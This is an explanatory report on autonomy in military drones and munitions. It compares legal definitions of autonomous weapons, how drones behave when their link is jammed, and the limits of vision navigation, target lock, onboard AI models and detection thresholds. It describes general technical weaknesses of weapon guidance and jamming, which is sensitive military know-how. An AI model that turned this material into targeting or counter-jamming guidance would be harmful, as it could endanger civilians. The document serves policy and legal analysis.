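# Autonomy and machine learning in drones and munitions: what independent decision-making would involve

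## What independent decision-making means in a weapon

Air-defence planners prepare for air threats such as crewed aircraft, missiles, drones and loitering munitions (expendable armed drones that can wait over an area before they attack). They expect future drones and munitions to keep working after they lose contact with their operators, to learn, and to select the best solution themselves. A weapon can have any one of these three abilities without the other two.

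Weapons with some independence are also much older than the forecast suggests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, go back to 1916. That year the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. presented a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same principle would steer boats and torpedoes. By the 1980s the United States had fielded the Patriot missile system and shipborne close-in guns, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person.

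Working without contact is the most ordinary of the three claims. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz describes a missile that homes on radar. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile. After a certain distance, it turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz says the radar might be on top of a school. Although the missile needs no operator in flight, it does not learn or weigh alternatives.

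A weapon can choose among targets without losing its communications link or using machine learning. The Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun on warships, has a mode for when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle. An operator switches on the algorithm, which then targets and hits the incoming missiles. Horowitz calls this kind of software essentially deterministic, meaning that it runs on fixed rules, and the crew stands by while it operates. Whether its choices are the "best" ones is harder to judge, because someone must first define "better".

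A weapon can also use machine learning without making decisions independently. For example, a pilot might fly a drone by radio while software draws boxes around vehicles on the pilot's screen. Developers trained the software on a large set of pictures, so it has learned, but the pilot still picks every target and the drone cannot attack anything if it loses the radio link. The software is a frozen model, which means its parameters do not change in use. A weapon that kept changing its own parameters during a mission would be doing online learning. To say that a weapon learns in this sense is a far stronger claim, and much harder to test.

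### The steps of an attack

The three claims become easier to check against a list of the jobs that somebody or something has to do in an attack:

1. Navigate: reach the area and stay there.
2. Detect: notice that something in the sensor picture stands out from the background.
3. Classify: decide what kind of thing it is, a truck or a tank, say.
4. Select: settle on this particular thing as the one to attack.
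5. Engage: steer to it and use force.
6. Assess: find out whether the attack worked.

Militaries divide the targeting sequence slightly differently. A common American version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. ICRC (2016), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, used "select" to cover searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. So people who disagree about whether a drone "selects" its targets may just be defining the word differently.

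A weapon can be autonomous in some of these steps and not in others. A cruise missile that finds its way without satellite signals is autonomous in navigation and perhaps in nothing else. The Bumblebee, a drone flying in Ukraine, waits for a person to select the target and can then carry out the rest of the attack itself, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A landmine cannot navigate, but a single pressure switch handles detection, selection and engagement.

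It also matters which step the machine takes over. The draft paper *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) compares two drones. One tracks a target that a human has already identified from their own knowledge of the situation. The other finds its own target and hands the tracking to a human. Each automates a single step, but the second raises much more serious worries because the machine has determined what the human is looking at. A label such as "autonomous drone" does not distinguish between the two.

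### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Cruise control is automation. The driver sets a speed and the car holds it by a fixed rule, whatever else is happening on the road.

In its automatic mode, the Phalanx is autonomous in the sense that matters for weapons, because no person picks the particular missile it fires at. It does this with 1980s software. Machine learning is separate from autonomy. It is a way of producing software from examples instead of hand-written rules. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes vision models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds. Many of those models are part of decision-support systems, which advise staff officers and cannot fire anything.

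The line between automation and autonomy is unclear. A 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by both Transformer and Lundgren and Wood, found "no clear technical distinction" between automated and autonomous systems. Lundgren and Wood treat the two as ends of a sliding scale. Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous, measuring this by how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree seems right for engineering but is awkward for law, because a legal rule must either apply to a weapon or not.

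The term "artificial intelligence" is an even worse guide to how independently a weapon operates, because the same weapon can count as AI under one definition and not under another. Horowitz calls the software of the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles, "good old-fashioned AI". Wood and colleagues adopt a definition under which an AI system can learn from data and improve its own behaviour, and the Phalanx doesn't meet that definition if it is read literally.

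In moral philosophy, an autonomous agent makes genuine decisions and answers for them. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without someone directing it at the time. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines so far only "execute processes", so when planners say that a munition will select the best solution itself, the claim is defensible only if it means that the munition's software will run a procedure to the end with nobody watching.

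### Three definitions

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, was updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026) points out in a working paper that the Directive defines the operator as a person, so "intervention" here means human intervention. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the definition depends mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

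American policy also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons. A Senate bill published on GovInfo describes these as weapons intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has already selected. They may still acquire, track and identify potential targets on their own.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, sensor readings trigger the attack when they match a target profile, the general pattern (a shape, a heat signature, a speed) that the weapon treats as a target. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The definition does not require AI, and it covers mines, ship guns and certain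 loitering munitions. Autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

The third wording comes from the expert group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system can still fit this description even if a human sets the parameters of the target or if someone can use it without killing anybody.

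The group adopted a changed version on 4 September 2026, which Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The components now need only be "operating together". The system must be able to find, choose and attack a target by itself, and the group added a condition that the attack "results in loss of life". Sari worries about how the definition applies to networks. If one sensor spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere checks it and a third machine fires, the "weapon system" may be a different set of parts each time, and a sensor might count as a component merely because it could supply data for an attack. The group's chair told delegates that "operating together" means the same as the phrase it replaced, but Sari doubts this.

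The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft of this paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. The wording may still change again. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the CCW states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

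### One drone under all three

Suppose an operator flying a small armed drone by its camera sees a truck and marks it on the screen. Jamming then cuts the signal, so nobody can call the drone back. The drone has target lock, software that follows a marked target and steers the drone to it, so it continues to the truck and hits it.

This drone falls outside all three definitions. A person selected the individual truck, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous in American terms. The Red Cross committee exempts locking on, and the CCW text requires the system itself to identify and select the target as well as engage it. Losing the link doesn't change the classification under any of the definitions. The deciding factor is selection, which Sari calls the "definitional core" in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

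The agreement no longer holds if the example changes slightly, so that the operator marks a type of truck and the drone picks a particular truck of that type after the signal drops.

| Definition | One marked truck | Any truck of a marked type | Any truck of that type, with nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Depends on whether the type is a "specific target group" | No change |
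| ICRC | Not autonomous | Autonomous | No change |
| CCW text of September 2026 | Outside | Inside, if the 2025 rider on target parameters still guides the reading | Open to argument |

The American entry in the middle column is disputed. Horowitz classes the radar-homing missile as semi-autonomous because a pilot judged the radar a legitimate target before firing. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles, the same family of weapon, among old systems that count as autonomous under the Directive's definition. Both readings are possible because the missile attacks a radar the pilot expected to find, but any matching signal triggers the attack. CCW delegations debated a similar question in August. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate supported keeping the riders because they clarify the position on predetermined target parameters.

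The phrase about loss of life explains the last column. Lundgren and Wood think it excludes very little, because the text requires only that a system be capable of killing people. Falling debris from a weapon built to hit objects, such as a drone that targets only empty vehicles, can do that.

A second complication is that a drone may be capable of more autonomy than it uses. If the same drone also has a mode in which it picks its own targets, it "can" select and engage them without an operator, so the Directive and the CCW text both seem to cover it even on a day when a person marks every truck. A software update could move a whole fleet from one class to the other without visibly changing the aircraft.

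The three definitions also leave open how long a human selection remains valid. Suppose the link to the operator is down when the marked truck drives under a bridge. Two similar trucks come out, and the software resumes tracking whichever looks closer to its stored picture. The definitions don't settle whether it has kept to the operator's selection or made a new one, and nobody can renew the selection while the link is down.

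### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human control with three labels. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither.

The operator of the drone with the marked truck goes from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop in perhaps a minute. Until the operator marks the truck, the attack cannot proceed without approval, so the human is in the loop. Once the software has locked on, the operator is on the loop and can break off the attack while the signal holds. When jamming cuts the signal, the operator is out of the loop. The aircraft and its software stay the same throughout, so the label has to describe a moment in an attack rather than the weapon. The phrase "human in the loop" in a manufacturer's brochure is therefore true only of the moments the manufacturer had in mind.

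Crews can also deliberately change whether a weapon counts as autonomous. A Phalanx crew does this by switching on the automatic mode. Lundgren and Wood mention missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance flight whose overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" after the drones find enemy positions.

The labels also don't fit the official definitions well. Many writers use "autonomous" and "out of the loop" as synonyms, and the Congressional Research Service equates the Directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones. But the Directive's definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Red Cross committee reports that human operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

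The loop in question also matters. Horowitz and Kahn separate the decision to begin a military operation, the process of choosing targets within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Humans can be involved in the first two and absent from the last. The three loop labels do not settle how much human judgment each use of force requires, a disputed standard that diplomats call meaningful human control.

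### Why the definitions differ

Lundgren and Wood argue that people want definitions for different purposes. A geneticist can correctly define a yellow Labrador by its genes, and a hunter can correctly define it by what it fetches. A weapon is man-made and has no natural boundary to discover, so Lundgren and Wood judge a definition mostly by whether it helps with the task at hand.

Some definitions of autonomy serve purposes that the governments using them prefer not to state. British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and then declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Because the definition was so demanding, the declaration did not require the country to give anything up. The Ministry of Defence has since softened the wording.

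The choice of definition has the largest consequences when it concerns learning. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field almost certainly cannot pass the testing that the law requires, so if learning is part of the definition, every autonomous weapon is illegal by definition. They would leave learning out of the general term and put self-modifying weapons in a separate class, which they think is worth banning in advance. The objection is fair, but it applies most strongly to the optional part of the 2022 definition, changing the rules, because a machine can change its internal state merely by registering that it has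 found a target.

Their own proposal starts with a short base definition, which covers any machine-based weapon system that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Optional parts specify how autonomous the system is, in which steps, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it operates alone or in a swarm. The phrase "if properly functioning" keeps a broken weapon under the rules even when it temporarily cannot select targets. This structure works well for analysis, but negotiators would find it harder to use because they would have to bargain over each optional part, and a treaty needs its signatories to agree on which weapons it covers.

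Mismatched terms already cause practical damage. Horowitz and Kahn say that the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic happened partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined "fully autonomous weapons" differently from the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems".

An air-defence crew trying to jam the drone needs to know which steps of the attack still depend on the radio link. The crew can't learn this from the legal classification, which addresses the lawyer's question of whether a person or the software selected the truck.

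## What a drone or munition can do after it loses its operator

A drone usually depends on two separate radio connections. The control link carries the operator's commands to the drone and sends video back. The drone also calculates its position from the signals of navigation satellites, such as those of GPS. Jamming can block one connection and leave the other working. A pilot can still fly a drone without satellite signals by watching the video, and a drone that has lost only its control link can still calculate its position accurately. When the control link is lost, the drone follows instructions set before take-off, which engineers call its lost-link behaviour.

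### Why links fail

Jamming, in which a transmitter near the front drowns the operator's signal in noise, is the best-known cause of a lost link. According to the news report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, jammers are everywhere on the front lines in Ukraine, and countless drones on both sides have crashed before reaching their targets.

Links also fail without enemy interference. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence institute, points out that radio control that needs a clear line of sight drops out at longer distances and behind barriers. A small attack drone descends at the end of its flight, so hills or houses are most likely to block the signal just when the pilot most needs the video.

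A satellite link can reach a drone behind a hill but can fail in a dive. The Hornet, an American-designed strike drone that Ukraine flies, connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal. In a steep dive or a hard turn, the antenna sometimes loses the satellite, according to a Business Insider article summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The article draws on an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Regiment of unmanned systems. The Hornet would therefore need some way to finish a dive without its operator, even if Russia did no jamming. An air-defence crew that jams the drone in its last seconds may be cutting a link it no longer needs.

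Goncharuk (2025), who runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones, argues in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that where neither a data link nor GPS is reliable, "the only option" is enough onboard intelligence for the machine to manage alone. Ukraine's National Guard, however, mostly uses fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable back to the pilot and so have no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*. The cable can tangle or break, and Tollast says that units often send two or three drones on a mission, partly as backup.

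Other drones form a mesh, passing the control signal from one aircraft to the next. Russian forces used a mesh to attack a passenger train in Zhytomyr, about 140 km from Kyiv, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026). Satellite links are also hard to jam. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that disrupting Starlink takes so much power that the jammer is easy to find. With all these methods, a person can still call off the attack, at least in principle, which isn't possible when a drone completes the attack alone.

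### Lost-link behaviours

Designers can choose among six basic responses, and some drones combine them.

| Behaviour | What the drone needs | Is there a new decision about force? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Its position and a safe way back | No |
| Wait, for example by circling | Its position and enough battery | No, as long as it only waits |
| Abort by landing, crashing or self-destructing | Very little | No new target, though the wreck lands somewhere |
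| Continue on a planned route | Its position | No, if the route ends at a fixed point that a person chose |
| Finish an attack already ordered | A way to keep following the marked target | No new selection, but nobody rechecks the old one |
| Search for a new target | Software that recognises targets | Yes |

Drones with the same technical ability can behave in opposite ways when they lose their link, depending on a choice about risk that someone made long before. Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, uses radar and computer vision to lock on to a target and intercept it. The company told Business Insider that people still confirm each engagement and that the drone destroys itself if its link breaks. A Hornet carries on after losing its link.

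Stopping can be dangerous. Goncharuk describes remote-controlled ground vehicles that evacuate the wounded in Ukraine. If one loses its radio link or GPS, it can stop, possibly in the line of fire with a casualty on board. If an armed drone breaks off, though, it at least won't attack anything that nobody has approved.

A drone can complete an attack just by following a preset route. The earliest Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flew programmed GPS routes to fixed coordinates with no operator input, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia’s drones deadlier—and harder to jam*. These drones had no control link to lose, and a planner had already decided where they would strike.

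Searching is different because the operator approves only a place and perhaps a type of object, and the software chooses the individual target. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian analyst describes an operator guiding a drone towards the right area, after which the drone looks for the target by itself. Ukrainian investigators say a Russian drone chose its own target when it killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

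### Keeping position without satellites

Every behaviour except aborting on the spot requires at least a rough estimate of the drone's position or its target's. If jamming has also blocked satellite navigation, that estimate has to come from onboard systems.

An inertial navigation unit measures acceleration and rotation. Adding up acceleration over time gives speed, and adding up speed gives distance travelled. The unit needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but adding up the measurements also adds up their errors. If the unit misreads acceleration by a constant amount *b*, its position estimate is off by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Real units have several kinds of error, and expensive ones drift far less than this, but the error keeps growing until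 something outside the unit corrects it.

A camera can provide a second estimate. In visual odometry, software compares each picture of the ground with the one before and calculates how the camera must have moved between them. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026), which tests such methods for drones with downward-facing cameras, describes the last step as aggregating these small movements. Their errors also add up, so the estimate tends to become less accurate as the drone flies farther.

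Stored maps can remove the accumulated position error. The software compares the view below with satellite images loaded before the flight. The right match gives the drone an absolute position again, however far its other estimates have drifted, but after a wrong match the software may report a wrong position with high confidence.

*NGPS* (2026), a paper on matching drone images to satellite images, lists several difficulties: the images differ in scale and resolution, the drone tilts, the ground has changed since the satellite passed over, and the onboard computer is small. The method works from 60 to 150 metres up, where the drone's view starts to resemble a satellite image. The paper reports that one improvement reduced matching failures by 32%, but at a flight speed of 4 m/s, which is about as fast as a person runs and much slower than many attack drones fly.

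*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), written by the winning team, describes a European contest that tested drones outside the laboratory. Nine teams tried to fly at low altitude without satellite navigation, and only three managed autonomous flights of more than 100 metres. Two of the three drifted so badly that they reached no more than two waypoints. Some teams tried matching colour satellite images, which proved "highly unreliable" so close to the ground. The winners navigated by the shape of the terrain instead. Even their drone drifted sharply when a vibration damper failed, and they found compasses unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete.

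Armies may do better than those research teams, which had no enemy. Zhluktenko says some Ukrainian systems can already fly a route by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company compares images with a map to make a final correction near the target. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, warns that Russia's Geran attack drones now navigate with stored Google map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). These claims come from a serving soldier, a manufacturer and an adviser to one side in the war, and none of them says how often the matching fails.

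Weather and surroundings limit vision-based navigation in ways that more combat experience will not fix. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that it works poorly in low visibility and where the surroundings change quickly. The best methods combine several types of sensor, and each sensor adds weight and uses power. Critics also doubt that it can work over the Pacific, where there is little terrain to match. Goncharuk replies that they overlook jamming and the shortage of drone pilots. Jamming and the pilot shortage are good reasons to want autonomy over the Pacific, but they are not evidence that a camera can find its position over open water.

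### How target lock follows an object and loses it

A drone that knows its own position can attack a bridge. To attack a moving truck, it also has to track the truck, which target lock does.

The operator marks a truck on the video, and the software stores a picture of it. In each new frame, the software searches near the truck's predicted position and picks the best match. If the truck appears left of centre, the drone steers left. The truck grows and changes shape in the video as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its stored picture.

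This updating also creates the main weakness. If the software updates its picture during the half second that a tree covers the truck, it may store part of the tree and follow that. Smoke, shadow, a similar vehicle alongside or a sharp turn can have the same effect. Even software that detects a poor match must be programmed to fly straight on, break off, or lock on to the nearest object that looks like the target. The last option replaces target lock with a search for a new target, and an outside observer may not be able to see the change.

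Armies use target lock because many attacks fail without it. A pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade said of a tank he had hit, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Russian forces also intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone that locked on and continued after losing its signal, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows. Because the enemy captured it, this footage is better evidence than a promotional film, but it shows only one flight.

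The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a target-lock module called TFL-1. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with software that could track targets through shadow and tree cover. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, in which hit rates for small piloted attack drones rose from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that tasks that had taken eight or nine drones often took only one or two.

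The arithmetic is plausible, since an army needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15% hit rate and between one and two at 75%. But CSIS relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, so the two sets of figures may agree partly because they reflect the same people's estimates. Hit rates also leave out what happened to the drones that missed. Whether a drone that loses its lock crashes in an empty field or hits the next vehicle along the road matters a great deal for the question of control.

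### Ukrainian practice in 2025 and 2026

Zhluktenko says all the systems now on the battlefield still have a human in the control loop to a considerable degree. A person finds and marks the target, and the drone can finish the approach if the link drops. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and reports significant progress in partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical for engaging targets. Steckler writes that most first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using video from the onboard camera, are only as effective as that pilot.

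Accounts of the Hornet differ on whether the operator chooses a target before the drone finds it. In Zhluktenko's version, the operator chooses the target and the drone's lock covers gaps in the Starlink connection. Euromaidan Press reported in June that Hornets can spot and home in on targets on their own, and that the operator's job is "just to approve" them. Both accounts could be true of different versions or modes. The operator has a veto in either case, but in the second account sees only what the software has selected. Stanovych (2026), in *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar*, reports a Ukrainian military claim of a Hornet strike 120 km behind the front.

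UNIAN's report on LITAVR, a drone from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, doesn't make clear whether the drone chooses its own target or only locks onto one already selected. It quotes Ukraine's Ministry of Defence as saying that the guidance system identifies the target and steers to it until impact, while the operator controls only the speed in the final phase. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which retells the same Business Insider article, says the system identifies the *selected* target, which would mean LITAVR has only target lock.

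The Fourth Law says that its TFL-1 module handles roughly the last 500 metres of the flight, where jamming is heaviest, after the pilot has selected the target. It claims that the module makes a mission two to five times as likely to succeed and adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone. The company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says a one-off demonstration of full autonomy would already be feasible but that mass deployment is "nowhere in sight".

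The ministry also said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's engagement cycle. The operator still makes the whole decision to use force, by choosing the target and ordering the attack, and the system does the rest. A manager at another Ukrainian manufacturer, Frontline Robotics, expects "practically autonomous" robot operations in real combat within 12 months, though he says they would not be fully autonomous. He has an interest in making that prediction.

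The most famous case is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Agents reportedly smuggled dozens of small attack drones into Russia on trucks and parked them near the bases, including one in Irkutsk, 4,300 km from Ukraine. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes pilots operating the drones remotely and puts the damage at up to 41 aircraft, which is Ukraine's own claim.

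Ukraine says that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads then activated automatically on detecting targets. This combines two rows of the table. Following the route is navigation along a path that people had planned. The warheads' activation is more ambiguous, because they might have been responding to one particular bomber or to anything shaped like a bomber. The distinction probably made little practical difference that day, because Ukraine had chosen the bases and aircraft on the tarmac of a bomber base are unusually clear targets, but it would make a large difference on a public road. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, judged around that time that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. The operation is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary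 drones could do in 2025.

### An authorisation that ages

The bombers in Operation Spiderweb were parked, so a decision to attack them was nearly as good an hour later. A decision to attack a moving vehicle goes out of date much faster.

Suppose an operator marks a military truck driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the link fails at that moment. After *t* seconds, the truck could be anywhere within 15*t* metres of where the operator last saw it.

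- After 10 seconds the radius is 150 metres and the area is 0.07 km².
- After 60 seconds the radius is 900 metres and the area is 2.5 km².

The delay is six times as long and the area is 36 times as large, because area grows with the square of time.

If the drone has no lock on the truck, it arrives where the truck used to be. Those 2.5 km² may contain several similar trucks. The operator approved an attack on only one vehicle, and the drone can no longer tell which one it was, so attacking any of them requires a new selection.

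A working target lock keeps the drone on the right truck, but the truck may now be 900 metres away in a street that the operator never looked at. When operators mark a target, they judge that the object is military, that an attack is worth making, and that the likely harm to people nearby is acceptable. Target lock doesn't update the operator's view of who is near the truck.

The circle is an upper limit, since trucks keep mostly to roads and an operator may know that the road ahead is empty for several kilometres. The operator's information can also go out of date without the target moving. A soldier on foot covers perhaps 90 metres in a minute, but can surrender in a second.

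TFL-1's 500-metre range looks fairly modest by this measure. A drone flying at 25 m/s covers that distance in 20 seconds, during which the truck could travel 300 metres and end up anywhere in 0.28 km². A drone sent 120 km behind the front at an assumed 100 km/h flies for 72 minutes, and the truck could travel 65 km in that time. If the operator chooses the target at launch, the approval is more than an hour old at impact, but it is only seconds old if a satellite link lasts until the final dive. A commander can also limit how old an approval gets by restricting the time and area of an attack before launch.

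### What fits on board

In theory, software could recheck the operator's judgment when the operator can't. It would have to detect, for example, that the truck has stopped beside a bus or that its crew has got out with their hands up. Steckler lists decisions of this kind as unsolved, including telling a working vehicle from a wreck, a combatant from a civilian, and a friend from an enemy. Such decisions require far more than a program that matches a patch of video from one frame to the next.

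*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines when models that handle many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots, might do such work on a drone. It finds that these models still can't match human drone operators in capability or speed. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't deal with many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. Large models can reason about context, but they have not proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many of the things a drone does in flight.

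Weight and power make the trade-off harder. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) compares data-centre chips, which can draw 300–380 watts or more each, with small onboard computers that draw 5–25 watts. The largest models run on several data-centre chips at once. The paper puts the energy that drones can carry at 90–260 watt-hours per kilogram. A one-kilogram battery that holds about 200 watt-hours, in the upper half of that range, could run a single 350-watt chip for 34 minutes or a 15-watt computer for 13 hours if none of its energy went to the motors.

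Memory also limits which models a drone can run. A model has to fit into the computer's working memory to run at a useful speed, and GovAI finds that today's frontier models, the most capable available, need too much memory for a drone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data-centre chips also split a calculation among many devices, while chips for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations. Steckler reports that even for object detection, a well-established task, the best models for small devices perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

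A drone can get round these limits by sending its data to a large computer elsewhere, but then it needs a link again, and GovAI warns that the enemy could jam or exploit that link. *CoDrone* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks that fit on board civilian drones are too shallow for complex surroundings, and that sending the work to a remote server introduces long delays. It proposes sharing the work between the drone and remote computers, which is sensible for a drone with a good connection but does not help one that has just lost its link.

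An army could instead use the large model before the link fails. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in California by the American company Scout AI. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone then blew up an unarmed truck with no human intervening in real time. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development. Planning in advance suits a parked truck at a test site, but it helps less as an authorisation goes out of date, because a plan made before take-off can't account for a bus that arrives afterwards.

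GovAI estimates that most drones will not have room for a model equal to today's frontier AI for at least one to three years. The estimate assumes that present hardware constraints persist and that model efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate, with ever smaller models matching what large ones do now. One to three years is the early end of the range, and the wait would be longer if efficiency gains slowed. By the time most drones could carry a model as capable as today's best, data centres would be running better ones. Large and expensive drones could carry capable models sooner than small, mass-produced ones.

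The estimate also covers only what a drone could physically carry. GovAI says that models will need to become faster and better at drone tasks to be useful in combat. A model may fit into memory but take ten seconds to answer, in which time the truck in the example could have moved 150 metres. It may also answer well in clear weather but badly in smoke. Steckler shares GovAI's caution but is a research scholar there, so the two sources are not fully independent.

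Armies can still field less capable systems in the meantime, and GovAI expects them to, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

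## How a weapon recognises and picks a target

Target lock works only after an operator has marked a target. A weapon that searches for its own targets has to choose them in software, using sensor readings and the instructions its users loaded before launch.

### From sensor reading to target

Suppose a drone with no link to its operator is filming a village's main road from above. Its software receives each frame as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour.

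Detection draws a box around each part of the image that looks like an object. Classification then gives each box a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". Many current programs do both in one pass and can only use labels from a fixed list. If "farm trailer" is not on the list, the program will either miss a trailer or label it as something it resembles.

The software next applies a confidence threshold, the score above which it treats a detection as real. If a truck scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the software keeps the detection at a threshold of 0.8 but discards it at 0.9, and the drone flies on.

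The remaining objects must match the target profile. A profile could be the single word "truck", or it could also require the truck to be inside a certain rectangle on the map, before three in the afternoon, in a column of at least four. People write these conditions, so when a weapon attacks without a communications link, the profile contains most of the human judgment about what to hit.

If several objects match the profile, the software ranks them. In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish software company Scaleout describes its own working version of the whole chain. Each pass through the software produces a label, a box, a confidence score and a time. The software then works out where each object is on the ground and scores all the current detections with a weighted formula. It keeps them in a single ranked list, and the drone pursues the object at the top.

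### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a real target or flag something that isn't one, which is a false alarm. Raising the threshold for flagging a target reduces false alarms but increases misses.

No threshold eliminates both missed targets and false matches, because the scores of military and civilian vehicles overlap. A muddy civilian lorry might score 0.85 while an army truck half hidden by a barn scores 0.6, so any threshold low enough to accept the army truck also accepts the lorry. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the weapon needs a better sensor, a closer look or a better program.

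How readily a weapon should classify something as a target depends on the harm a miss or a false alarm would do. For a ship's gun facing incoming missiles over open sea, a miss could sink the ship, while a false alarm usually wastes some ammunition. For a weapon used over a village, a false alarm could kill a family, and a miss would let an army truck escape.

Misses and false alarms also affect different people. A unit that sends out an expendable drone notices every miss, because it has lost a drone for nothing. It may never learn about a false alarm, and might even count it as a hit. Units therefore have a reason to want a lower threshold than the people on the road would choose.

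### Matching a fixed signature

Older weapons recognise targets by a signature that engineers measured and stored in advance. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s, recognises radars by their signals. Its crew chooses the list of signals to store and launches the munition towards an area where they expect to find air-defence radars. Harpy circles there, compares the signals it receives with the list to find an individual radar that matches, and dives on it.

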